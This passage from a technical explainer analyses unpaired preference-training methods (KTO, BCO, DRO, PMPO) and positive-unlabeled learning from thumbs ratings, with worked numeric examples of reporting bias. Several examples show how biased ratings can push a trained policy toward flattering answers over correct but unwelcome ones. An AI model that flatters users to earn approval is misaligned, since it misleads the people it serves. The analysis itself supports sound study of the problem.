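Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many answers during training. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but useful. In one experiment, leaving out z₀ lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 3.6 on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks.

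The table below shows one update with β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and both weights set to 1. The last column shows how strongly each rating pushes the log-probability of its answer up or down.

| Rating | r | r − z₀ | Value | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 10 | 5 | 0.62 | +0.0235 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 5 | 0.38 | −0.0235 |
| Thumbs-up | −45 | −50 | 0.007 | +0.0007 |

If training could adjust each log-probability separately, a step of size 10 would make the first answer 26% more likely and the second 21% less likely. The third would barely change, although a user liked it and the policy has made it far less likely than before. Cross-entropy applied to the same quantity would give the third answer a gradient about 150 times as large. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that KTO's flat curves protect against mislabelled ratings but can also keep it from learning from correct but difficult examples.

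When users disagree about an answer, KTO in effect holds a vote. If a share p of the ratings for that answer are thumbs-up, the average value is

[p · λ_D − (1 − p) · λ_U] · σ(β(r − z₀)) + a constant

With z₀ fixed, the sign of the bracket determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. With equal weights, the direction follows the majority of raters, however narrow the majority. Cross-entropy would settle at a score that reflects the split, while KTO keeps moving the score in the same direction until the curve flattens.

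The majority opinion among raters may not be the majority opinion among users. In the running example, 62.5% of users approve of a typical answer but 60% of raters disapprove, so KTO would make that answer less likely.

KTO assumes that thumbs-up are a sample of the desirable answers to each prompt and thumbs-down a sample of the undesirable ones. Its weights can correct for a constant κ, as shown below, but not for a κ that varies by prompt. In the earlier table of 10,000 answers, 62% of the ratings for writing were thumbs-up, compared with 25% for code. Even if that gap arose only because programmers are quicker to complain, KTO with equal weights would reinforce the typical writing answer and suppress the typical coding answer. The probability the coding answer loses has to go to other answers, possibly ones nobody has rated.

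### Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, applies cross-entropy to the implied reward. They justify it through an inequality that links this loss to DPO. For any numbers a and b,

(1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b)

Let a be the implied reward of a thumbs-up answer, and b the negative of the implied reward of a thumbs-down answer to the same prompt. The classifier's total loss on the two answers is the logarithm of (1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)), which expands to 1 + e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b). The DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms, 1 + e^(−(a + b)). The other two terms are positive, so the classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and making the classifier loss small also makes the DPO loss small.

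The bound can be very loose, however. If the liked answer has a reward of 1 and the disliked answer −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier loss is 0.63. If the rewards are 5 and 3, the DPO loss is the same because the gap is the same, but the classifier loss rises to 3.06 because it penalizes the disliked answer's positive reward. BCO therefore subtracts a shift δ from every reward, halfway between the average reward of thumbs-up answers and that of thumbs-down answers. In the second example, δ is 4, which brings the classifier loss back to 0.63. Even with this shift, the bound is not an equality, and the two losses can have different minima.

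The argument also needs thumbs-up and thumbs-down to come from the same prompts. To approximate this, BCO multiplies the loss on each thumbs-down by

w(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

where p⁺(x) is the share of all thumbs-up that come from prompt x and p⁻(x) is the share of all thumbs-down. Applied to topics in the earlier table, the weights work out as follows.

| Topic | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight per thumbs-down | Weighted thumbs-down |
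|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 128 | 80 | 2.40 | 192 |
| Code | 72 | 220 | 0.49 | 108 |

Both topics now have two thumbs-up for every three weighted thumbs-down, so whether an answer is code or prose no longer helps the model predict its rating. The weights remove the difference between the topics whether it arose because coding answers are worse or because programmers complain more. This can discard a real difference in quality, but the policy doesn't need that information because it only has to choose between answers to the same prompt.

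### Why prompt weights can't correct the answers' ratings

With exact weights, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when an answer's shifted reward equals

log[(odds of a thumbs-up for this answer) / (odds of a thumbs-up for this prompt)]

where both odds come from the ratings. If κ depends only on the prompt, it divides the odds in the numerator and the denominator equally, and cancels. BCO can therefore absorb a constant κ or one that varies by prompt.

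If κ depends on the answer, it doesn't cancel. In the earlier example, the correct but unwelcome answer got 7 thumbs-up and 24 thumbs-down per 1,000, while the flattering answer to the same prompt got 30 and 12. If the assistant gives both equally often, the prompt gets 37 thumbs-up for every 36 thumbs-down. Dividing by these odds changes the answers' odds from 0.29 and 2.5 to 0.28 and 2.43. The flattering answer's odds are still 8.6 times as high, although more users approve of the correct one. The weight depends only on the prompt, so it can't change how two answers to that prompt compare.

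Jung and colleagues assume that the two sets of ratings differ only in their prompts. They estimate the weights with a small classifier that reads a prompt and predicts whether its rating was positive. Their formula uses the predicted odds directly, which is correct when the log has equal numbers of each rating. With 200 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, the predicted odds for code prompts are 72/220 = 0.33, while the correct weight is 0.49. The odds are off by the same factor for every prompt, so the error acts like a class weight and a single multiplication can correct it.

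The weights also make BCO learn less from complaints about the tasks an assistant does worst, because prompts that rarely earn praise get small weights. Jung and colleagues tried the reverse, giving extra weight to thumbs-up on prompts that mostly draw thumbs-down. This method did best on one of three datasets, but on another it did worse than using no prompt weights.

In one experiment, most thumbs-up came from one collection of tasks and most thumbs-down from another. When only a quarter of the data had both signs for the same prompts, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the starting model on the collection that supplied most of the thumbs-down, while weighted BCO did better. In another experiment, a small model's win rate against GPT-3.5's answers was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

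For the win-rate test, Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs ratings from UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Every answer got a rating, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down prompts differed only because some tasks had better answers. The results support prompt weighting, but they don't show how BCO performs when people choose what to rate.

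### A baseline for each prompt

KTO's reference point is the same for a whole batch and BCO's shift is the same for all ratings, but the term they stand in for, log Z(x), varies by prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to estimate a baseline V(x) from the prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), minimises the average of

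½ · [F − V(x) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]²

The optimal policy and its baseline are provably the only solution when the log covers every answer the reference model could write, even if some answers are much rarer in the log than others. This assumption fails in products where users never rate some kind of answer.

With F equal to 1 or 0, the method fits an answer's share of thumbs-up, not its log-odds, so κ doesn't cancel exactly. For the earlier example of two answers with 80% and 50% approval, the gap between their thumbs-up shares is 30 percentage points if κ is 1, 33 if it is 2.5 and 26 if it is 6. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy gives the better answer 95%, 96% or 93% of the time, respectively. DRO is therefore fairly robust to a constant or prompt-dependent κ, provided V(x) is accurate. In a log with one rating per prompt,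 V(x) has to be estimated from ratings on similar prompts. If κ depends on the answer, the better answer can end up with the lower share, and no baseline for the prompt can reverse that.

Richemond and colleagues report that DRO clearly beat KTO on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. *UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) leaves out V(x) and fits a rescaled implied reward to 1 after a thumbs-up and 0 after a thumbs-down. Leaving out V(x) amounts to setting Z(x) to 1 for every prompt. If thumbs-down ratings are common for a prompt, they lower the implied rewards of all its answers.

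### Learning from rejections alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, separate the two kinds of rating so that either can be missing. For each prompt, their method, PMPO, maximises

α · (average log π of accepted answers) − (1 − α) · (average log π of rejected answers) − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is safe on its own because probabilities add up to 1, which limits how far the probability of accepted answers can rise. The second term has no such limit, because log π falls towards minus infinity as an answer's probability approaches zero. It also doesn't specify which answers should become more likely instead. The KL term, which runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in RLHF, does this by penalising the policy for assigning low probability to answers the reference model would give.

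Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A receives 40% of the rejections and B 60%. With rejections only, α is 0, and the objective is, up to a constant,

(0.5β − 0.4) · log π(A) + (0.5β − 0.6) · log π(B)

With β at 2, the factors are 0.6 and 0.4, so the best policy gives A 60% of the time. With β at 1.25, that rises to 90%. With β at 1.1, the factor for B is negative, and the objective improves without limit as B's probability falls to zero. Training with a weak KL term therefore eliminates an answer that was only slightly worse than the other.

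Abdolmaleki and colleagues state that stable learning from rejections requires β to exceed 1 − α. That threshold is 1 in this example, but preventing the collapse takes a β above 1.2, because B makes up a larger share of the rejections than of the reference model's answers. In their tests on simulated robots, learning from rejections alone also needed a β above 1, while learning from acceptances alone worked at every setting they tried.

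The formula assumes that the labelled answers come from the reference model. It uses only each answer's share of the acceptances and its share of the rejections, so reporting rates cancel if they are constant or depend only on the prompt. This cancellation requires many ratings per prompt. With only one rating per prompt, each prompt contributes either an acceptance or a rejection, and prompts with a high κ mostly contribute rejections. Reporting that depends on the answer changes the shares, so PMPO can't correct for it.

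### When thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up

In the first step of KTO training, every rating pushes equally hard, so the 30 thumbs-down in the running example supply 60% of the total push. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights such that

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

where n_D and n_U are the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. With λ_U at 1, this puts λ_D between 1.5 and 2.25. They suggest a lower ratio for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters more, such as preventing toxic answers.

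The weights change how much approval an answer needs before KTO makes it more likely. The table follows from the voting formula above, with λ_U = 1.

| λ_D | Thumbs-up needed among ratings | True approval needed if κ = 1 | True approval needed if κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 2.25 | 31% | 31% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 29% | 50% |

Weighting each thumbs-up by 1.5 gives the two kinds of rating equal total weight. The required approval is then the true average, whether that average is 40% or 62.5%. Balancing the ratings this way cancels a constant κ even if its value is unknown. KTO then reinforces answers that are better than average. Randomly dropping ten thumbs-down would have the same effect on average but waste data.

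Balancing does not reveal the average approval rate, because the calculation uses only the 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, which fit any rate from 2% to 97%, as shown earlier. Setting the threshold at 50% true approval would require λ_D to equal κ, which the log doesn't contain. Balancing the whole log also can't correct for differences in reporting between writing and code, because KTO uses one pair of weights for both.

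The difference matters most for methods that take the class prior as an input. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, assume that for every prompt, a share α of the reference model's answers is preferred and the rest are not. They train the policy to match the distribution of preferred answers, and limit each answer's probability to 1/α times its probability under the reference model. They also assume that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the same mix of prompts.

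A prompt might have two equally common answers, where 80% of users approve of one and 45% approve of the other. Overall approval is then 62.5%, and the better answer accounts for 64% of the approved answers. If reporting rates depend only on approval, setting α to 0.625 leads the policy to give the better answer 64% of the time, as intended. Setting α to 0.4, the thumbs-up share in the log, raises this to about 70%. Takahashi and colleagues treat α as a setting that also controls how far the policy may move, so tuning α for good test scores wouldn't recover the class prior either.

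*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also requires an assumed share of good answers, which stays fixed throughout training. The method trains on a few labelled pairs and many unlabelled answers.

### What the imbalance experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers from a balanced dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. At the most extreme setting, with ten undesirable answers for each desirable one, they raised λ_D to 13.33. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete pairs.

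Every desirable answer had the same chance of being kept, so discarding answers in this way simulates a constant κ of 10, which class weights can correct. The experiment would have been much harder if the researchers had mostly discarded correct but unwelcome answers.

Poorly chosen weights can lower benchmark scores. On balanced data, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0, and reducing it from 1 to 0.5 lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

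Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, tested imbalanced ratings on a language model that refines a whole answer in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. They removed either thumbs-up or thumbs-down examples and adjusted the weights so that both kinds kept equal total influence. Removing thumbs-up examples reduced the model's win rate much more than removing thumbs-down examples, probably because a good example shows the model what to write, while a bad one rules out only one of many possible answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly reports that in paired training, the quality of the preferred answers mattered much more than that of the rejected ones.

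Negative examples can still matter more in some settings. In a robot stacking task, Abdolmaleki and colleagues started with recordings that included many failures. Imitating all of them earned a reward of 24, and learning only from accepted actions earned 27. Imitating everything while avoiding rejected actions earned 77, and using all three signals earned 93. They built the dataset to make this effect strong, with few accepted examples and many bad ones to avoid.

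The first pattern seems more relevant for most chatbots, since the starting model already writes reasonable answers. Under this pattern, the shortage of thumbs-up ratings also does more harm. In the running example, users approve of 625 answers, but only 20 of those are available as positive examples. Class weights can make those 20 count more, but can't add the variety of the other 605.

### Comparisons with paired training

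Most comparisons of paired and unpaired training use the same preference data for both. For unpaired training, researchers split each pair into two examples, marking the preferred answer as a thumbs-up and the other as a thumbs-down. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) instead labels programs by whether they pass tests. *Bathys* (2026) compares the methods on agents that search the web.

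| Date | Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pairs from UltraFeedback, split | GSM8K score of 53.5 with KTO, 40.0 with DPO |
| 2024 | Jung and colleagues | Pairs from Anthropic-HH, split | KTO gained about half as much as DPO |
| 2024 | Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Answers ranked by a reward model | PMPO competitive with DPO |
| August 2026 | *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | Programs that pass or fail tests | KTO ahead of DPO on five of seven scores, with gaps of at most 1.2 points |
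| November 2026 | *Bathys* | Search agents, 200 test questions | KTO raised accuracy at both model sizes and DPO lowered it |

KTO's large lead in the first row is unusual. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no significant difference between KTO and DPO on another model family, Pythia. They used the same learning rate for both methods in most experiments, but found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times DPO's rate. Their comparison may therefore have understated KTO's performance. They expect DPO to do better when the preferences contain little noise or contradiction.

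In Jung and colleagues' tests on split pairs, cross-entropy with the reward shift performed about as well as DPO. The choice of loss and baseline can therefore matter as much as whether the data are paired.

In the *Bathys* results, KTO raised accuracy and DPO lowered it at both model sizes, but the test had few questions. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% before preference training, 57.0% after KTO and 49.5% after DPO. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 65.0%, 66.5% and 63.5%, so KTO's gain at the larger size amounts to three questions.

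Split pairs are also much easier to learn from than a real log. Every prompt has one positive and one negative example, so the classes are balanced, and no ratings are missing. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by keeping only one randomly chosen answer per prompt. On UltraFeedback, KTO's GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 50.0, still well above DPO's. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the same change cut the training data by 72%, and KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO, each with a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Random selection removes the pairing, but it doesn't simulate users choosing what to rate.

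Neither the 2024 comparisons nor the code study used thumbs ratings that users had volunteered. The UltraFeedback labels, for example, came from GPT-4's scores. *ToolRec* (2026) comes closer to real use by applying KTO to clicks and non-clicks on queries suggested by an on-device assistant. It limits the weight on non-clicks because a user who ignores a suggestion hasn't necessarily rejected it.

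Liu and colleagues applied KTO to reactions that users wrote in real chats. The results, described earlier, were mixed and less encouraging than those from split pairs.

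## Learning when only approval is recorded

Many products record only likes, copies or thumbs-up. In the running example, such a log contains 20 answers with a thumbs-up and 980 with no recorded rating. Most of the methods in the previous section need both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Without thumbs-down, a developer can treat a missing rating as disapproval or use positive-unlabeled (PU) learning.

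### Silence as disapproval

The simplest approach is to label each thumbs-up 1 and every other answer 0, then train a classifier. With enough data, the classifier learns the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up, which is q · s₊. Meta's model for predicting Love reactions, which a later section covers, estimates a similar quantity. An answer can score well because many users like it, or because the users who like it are unusually likely to give a thumbs-up.

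Suppose two answers give the same interview advice, but one also congratulates the user on their ambition. Users approve of the plain answer 90% of the time, and 2% of those who approve give it a thumbs-up. They approve of the flattering answer 60% of the time, and 6% of those who approve give it a thumbs-up. The plain answer then has a 1.8% chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one 3.6%. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance, β is 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy flatters 67% of the time. If the reward were the logarithm of the true approval rate, it would flatter 40% of the time.

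### Oversampling the thumbs-up

When thumbs-up are very rare, developers often rebalance the data before training. For example, a log of a million answers might have 1,000 thumbs-up and 999,000 silent answers, a thumbs-up share of 0.1%. Keeping all the thumbs-up and a random 9,000 of the silent answers raises the share to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a thumbs-up by 111, from 1:999 to 1:9, so a classifier trained on the smaller dataset overestimates the log-odds by log(111), or about 4.7.

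As with a constant reporting ratio, the classifier's ranking of answers is unaffected, but its probabilities are too high. An answer that it gives a 50% chance of a thumbs-up has a true chance of about 0.9%. Because the developer chose the sampling rates, they can correct the probabilities by subtracting 4.7 from the log-odds, which isn't possible when the reporting ratio is unknown.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

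Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, introduced a correction that needs only one extra number. Under the SCAR assumption, s₊ is the same for every approved answer, so

approval probability = chance of a thumbs-up / s₊

If an answer has a 1.6% chance of a thumbs-up and users rate 3.2% of the answers they approve of, its approval probability is 50%. A developer who wrongly assumes a rating rate of 2% would calculate 80%. For an answer with a 2.4% chance of a thumbs-up, the same mistake gives an impossible 120%, so the developer can at least tell that the assumed rate is too low. Assuming too high a rate lowers the estimates, so it can't be detected this way.

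The division also needs an accurate estimate of the chance of a thumbs-up. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, caution that it works only with well-calibrated classifiers. For example, about 1.6% of the answers given a 1.6% chance should get a thumbs-up. Calibration is hard to check at such low rates. Among 1,000 of these answers, we would expect 16 thumbs-up, but anything from 8 to 24 would be unsurprising, and those two counts correspond to approval of 25% and 75%.

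Developers who oversampled answers with a thumbs-up must correct for this before dividing by s₊. If 62.5% of users approve and 0.1% of answers get a thumbs-up, s₊ is 0.16%. Dividing 0.1% by 0.16% recovers the 62.5% approval rate. If oversampling raised the thumbs-up share to 10%, dividing that share by 0.16% would give 6,250%.

### Measuring errors without examples of disapproval

Other PU methods put the correction into the training loss. Let ℓ₊ be the loss on an answer if the user approved of it, and ℓ₋ the loss if the user disapproved. Developers want a model with a low average loss over all answers, called the risk:

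risk = q · E_approved[ℓ₊] + (1 − q) · E_disapproved[ℓ₋]

Here q is the class prior and E is an average over the group in the subscript. Under SCAR, the thumbs-up are a random sample of the approved answers, so they can supply the first average. The log has no sample of disapproved answers for the second one. But the full set of answers is a mixture of the two groups:

E_all[ℓ₋] = q · E_approved[ℓ₋] + (1 − q) · E_disapproved[ℓ₋]

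Rearranging this gives the missing term as E_all[ℓ₋] − q · E_approved[ℓ₋]. Substituting it into the risk, and using thumbs-up for approved answers, gives

risk = q · E_up[ℓ₊] + E_all[ℓ₋] − q · E_up[ℓ₋]

The log and q are enough to calculate the right-hand side. The subtraction removes the loss that approved answers contribute when the formula counts every answer as disapproved.

The earlier log of 10,000 answers, half writing and half code, shows the formula at work. Without its thumbs-down it has 128 thumbs-up for writing and 72 for code. Consider a crude classifier that predicts approval for all writing and disapproval for all code, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Code accounts for 36% of the thumbs-up and writing for 64%, so the estimated risk is

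0.625 × 0.36 + 0.5 − 0.625 × 0.64 = 32.5%

The classifier is wrong about 2,250 coding answers that users liked and 1,000 writing answers that they disliked, so its actual error rate over the 10,000 answers is 32.5%. Counting silence as disapproval would put its error rate at 49%. Under the same scoring, a classifier that always predicts disapproval would appear much better, with an error rate of 2%, even though it is actually wrong about 62.5% of the answers.

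The average over all answers has to include the ones with a thumbs-up. In the running example, approval is 605/980, or 61.7%, among the 980 silent answers and 62.5% overall. The gap is much larger in datasets where people label a large share of the positives. Bekker and Davis explain in their survey that PU methods differ in which of these two rates they call the class prior, depending on whether the positives come from the same sample as the unlabeled cases or from a separate one. Anyone using PU software needs to check which rate it requires.

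### Why the estimate can fall below zero

The formula is unbiased for a model chosen in advance, so its errors would average out over many logs. But training selects the model that scores best on a single log, and a large network can improve its score by exploiting the term the formula subtracts.

Suppose a network memorises the 20 thumbs-up in the running example, giving each a score of 10 and every other answer −5. With the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, ℓ₋ is about 10 for the memorised answers and 0.007 for the rest. The average of ℓ₋ over all 1,000 answers is 0.21, but the formula subtracts 0.625 × 10 = 6.25, so the estimated risk is about −6. Raising the memorised scores to 20 lowers the estimate to about −12. The network's real risk is about 3, because it predicts disapproval for 605 answers that users liked. Predicting 62.5% approval for every answer would have a risk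 of 0.66.

A real loss can't be negative, and Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, use this fact to correct the estimate:

risk = q · E_up[ℓ₊] + max(0, E_all[ℓ₋] − q · E_up[ℓ₋])

The difference inside the brackets estimates the loss on disapproved answers, so any value below zero must be an error. Once it reaches zero, lowering it further does not reduce the training loss. The maximum can only raise the new estimate, so it is biased upwards, but Kiryo and colleagues guarantee a smaller mean squared error for some losses.

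The change limits overfitting, but the risk estimated on the training data is still unreliable. The memorising network above would now have an estimated risk of almost exactly 0, still far from 3. On a fresh log, whose thumbs-up the network hasn't memorised, the formula would give about 3.1. Developers therefore need to set some thumbs-up aside for evaluation, even if they have few.

### Where the class prior comes from

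All of these methods need q or s₊. Either can be computed from the other, but as already shown, the log doesn't determine either one. The random rating requests described earlier are the most direct way to estimate them.

Without such requests, developers must rely on assumptions about the answers. One of Elkan and Noto's estimators takes answers that got a thumbs-up but weren't used to train the classifier, and averages the classifier's predicted chance of a thumbs-up over them. This average equals s₊ if users always approve of answers like those. In the log of writing and code, the predicted chances are 2.56% for writing and 1.44% for code. Since 64% of the thumbs-up are for writing, the average is 2.16%. Dividing the overall thumbs-up rate of 2% by this average gives an estimated approval rate of 93%. This is too high, even though SCAR holds and the classifier is perfect, because users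 dislike a fifth of the writing answers and more than half of the coding answers.

A newer estimator, best-bin estimation, looks for a group of answers where approval is certain. It ranks answers by how closely they resemble those that received a thumbs-up. For each cut-off in the ranking, it divides the share of all answers that fall above the cut-off by the share of thumbs-up answers that do. The lowest ratio is its estimate of the class prior. If topic is the only feature, the best group is writing, and the estimate is 78%, the same as in the earlier irreducibility example. The estimate would be correct if the features also picked out an anchor set, such as 1,000 unit conversions that pleased everyone.

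Sampling noise would still be a problem. The conversions should get 32 of the 200 thumbs-up, but they could easily get 22, which would make the ratio 91%, or 42, which would make it 48%. Picking the lowest ratio from many groups also favours groups that happened to get extra thumbs-up.

Bekker and Davis compared nine estimators on standard classification datasets. Elkan and Noto's method had an average error of 27 percentage points, while Bekker and Davis's own method had the lowest, at 8 points. These datasets have fairly objective classes, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Errors on thumbs ratings could be larger, because people with different tastes can disagree about the same answer.

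### What a wrong class prior changes

If the developer assumes the wrong s₊, every estimated approval probability is off by the same factor, so the answers keep their order. The effect on a trained policy depends on how the developer turns approval into a reward. The table below uses two answers to one prompt, with true approval rates of 50% and 30%, and a reference model that gives them equally often. The last three columns show how often the policy gives the better answer.

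| Assumed s₊ | Estimated approval | Reward is log of approval, β = 1 | Reward is approval, β = 0.1 | Reward is log-odds, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (correct) | 50% and 30% | 62.5% | 88% | 70% |
| 2% | 80% and 48% | 62.5% | 96% | 81% |
| 5% | 32% and 19% | 62.5% | 78% | 66% |

If the reward is the logarithm of approval, the factor becomes a constant that cancels, so a wrong rate does no harm. If the reward is approval itself, a wrong rate has the same effect as changing β. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, a wrong rate changes the gap between two answers by an amount that depends on how popular they are, which makes log-odds the worst of the three in this respect. None of these errors makes the policy favour the worse answer.

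Thresholds are more sensitive to the assumed s₊. A team that keeps answers with at least 50% estimated approval will keep everything above 31% true approval if it assumes an s₊ of 2%, but only answers above 78% if it assumes 5%.

A wrong q in the PU risk has a similar effect. The best-bin estimate of 78% would make a flexible classifier overestimate approval by a quarter, so code would appear to have 56% approval instead of 45%. If the classifier had to answer yes or no, it would then accept all coding answers. The PU risk would give an error rate of 22% for accepting everything and 28% for accepting only writing. The real error rates are 37.5% and 32.5%, so the wrong prior would lead to choosing the worse classifier.

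Overestimating the class prior can also erase differences among the best answers. If the assumed prior is 1.6 times the true value, any answer with true approval above 62.5% would have an estimate above 100%. A flexible model pushes its estimates for all such answers towards 100%, so they no longer distinguish an answer with 70% approval from one with 95%. With a small model, the overestimate can even change the order of answers, because the model can't fit every answer well and the assumed prior affects which errors increase the loss most.

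Differences in s₊ between answers cause a more serious error. The flattering answer above got twice as many thumbs-up as the better plain one, and dividing both counts by the same constant leaves it ahead, so no choice of class prior can correct the error. The worse answer ranks higher whenever its advantage in reporting exceeds the better answer's advantage in approval, which is a factor of 1.5 here.

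Some violations of SCAR preserve the order of the answers. In their survey, Bekker and Davis describe a "probabilistic gap" assumption, under which people are more likely to label cases that are more clearly positive. If delighted users press thumbs-up more often, an answer with 90% approval might have an s₊ of 5% and one with 60% approval an s₊ of 2%. The chances of a thumbs-up are then 4.5% and 1.2%. The ranking is still right, but the better answer appears 3.75 times as good instead of 1.5 times. A policy trained on the logarithm of these chances with β = 1 would give the better answer 79% of the time instead of 60%.

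Differences in s₊ that depend only on the prompt cancel in the trained policy, as differences in κ did earlier. Here, though, they cancel only if the reward is the logarithm of the thumbs-up probability.

### When reporting depends on recorded features

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) replaces SCAR with a weaker assumption, "selected at random" (SAR). Under SAR, s₊ can depend on anything the log records, such as topic or device, but approved cases with the same recorded features all have the same chance of a label.

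Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the writing answers they like and 4% of the coding answers they like. The log of 10,000 answers then contains 80 thumbs-up for writing and 90 for code, so code looks slightly better although users like fewer of the coding answers. If the team knows the two rates, it can count each writing thumbs-up as 1/0.02 = 50 liked answers and each coding thumbs-up as 1/0.04 = 25, which recovers the true totals of 4,000 and 2,250.

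The usual inverse-probability weighting can't train a classifier on such data, because disapproved answers are never labelled and so get no weight. Bekker and colleagues get around this with negative weights. Each thumbs-up counts 1/s₊ times as an approved answer and 1 − 1/s₊ times as a disapproved one, while each silent answer counts once as disapproved. For a thumbs-up on a writing answer, the weights are 50 and −49. The −49 cancels the 49 answers from satisfied but silent users that were wrongly counted as disapproved. If s₊ is constant, this method is the same as the unbiased PU risk above.

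Underestimating a reporting rate causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. If a team thinks the rate for code is 2% when it is 4%, it will count 4,500 approved coding answers, which is 2,250 too many. If it thinks the rate is 8%, it will count 1,125 too few. Bekker and colleagues show that the resulting bias in the risk depends only on the rates for approved answers and grows as the model's predictions become more extreme.

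Usually nobody knows these rates, and learning them from the log takes two further assumptions. The first is that s₊ depends on fewer features than approval does. Otherwise the log couldn't separate low approval from low reporting. A team might assume that topic and device affect reporting but the wording of the answer doesn't. It can then group the log by topic and device and assume SCAR holds within each group. The second assumption has to determine the class prior in every group. For instance, the team might assume that each group contains some recognisable answers that please everyone. Adding features quickly makes the groups small. With 18 topics, three devices, and new and returning users, there are 108 groups, so 200 thumbs-up would average fewer than two per group.

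Bekker and Davis avoid splitting the data by training one model of approval and one of reporting. Their method, SAR-EM, estimates the chance that each unlabeled case is positive, retrains both models on those estimates, and repeats. They point out that an explanation in which positives are rare and all of them are labeled would fit the data equally well. To avoid this solution, the method shrinks the estimated reporting rates at every round, so a preference for low reporting rates is built into it. ImplicitRM, the reward model of Wang and colleagues, also estimates approval and reporting together.

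The assumption that wording affects only approval is doubtful for thumbs ratings. Praise in an answer can change both whether users like it and whether they press the button, and this is where a reward model most needs correcting. If the reporting model left out wording, the method would attribute all the extra thumbs-up to approval. Unrecorded influences on reporting, such as a user's mood, can also violate SAR. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, say that such data cannot be modelled unless the missing variables become available.

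### How far SCAR can be tested

Teisseyre and colleagues also offer a statistical test of SCAR. Under SCAR, labelled cases should look like a random sample of all positive cases, but most positive cases are unlabelled, so the test first approximates the full set. It trains a classifier to predict labels, then adds the highest-scoring unlabelled cases to the labelled ones until the set is as large as the class prior implies. It then draws many random samples from this set (300 in the experiments) and checks whether the labelled cases differ from the set more than the random samples do.

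On seven real datasets, a version of the test based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature, kept the false alarm rate below the intended 5%. Its power to detect violations varied widely. It detected one mild form of selective labelling in 95% of runs on a breast cancer dataset and 6% of runs on an image segmentation dataset. These experiments labelled half of the positive cases, compared with 3.2% in the running example. Overestimating the class prior often caused too many false alarms, because negative cases then entered the approximate set of positives.

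Even with the correct class prior, the test can give the wrong result when approved and disapproved answers look alike. In the log of writing and code with a constant s₊ of 3.2%, every writing answer has a higher predicted chance of a thumbs-up than any coding answer. To reach 6,250 approved answers, the procedure would take all 5,000 writing answers and 1,250 coding answers, a set that is 80% writing. Only 64% of the 200 thumbs-up are for writing, so the test would reject SCAR even though it holds. If satisfied users were 2.25 times as likely to rate writing as code, 80% of the thumbs-up would be for writing, and the test would fail to detect that SCAR is violated. Teisseyre and colleagues prove that the test controls its false alarm rate when the approximate set matches the true positives, and their analysis links the quality of that set to how well the classes separate.

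A sounder check needs some true labels, which a team could get by requesting ratings on random answers. It could then compare the approved answers that had already received a thumbs-up with those that hadn't. Under SCAR, the two groups should have the same mix of topics, lengths and styles. At a 3.2% reporting rate, 250 approved answers would include only about eight that already had a thumbs-up, so the team would do better to compare all 250 with all the thumbs-up answers in the log.

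### Personalisation with other people's texts

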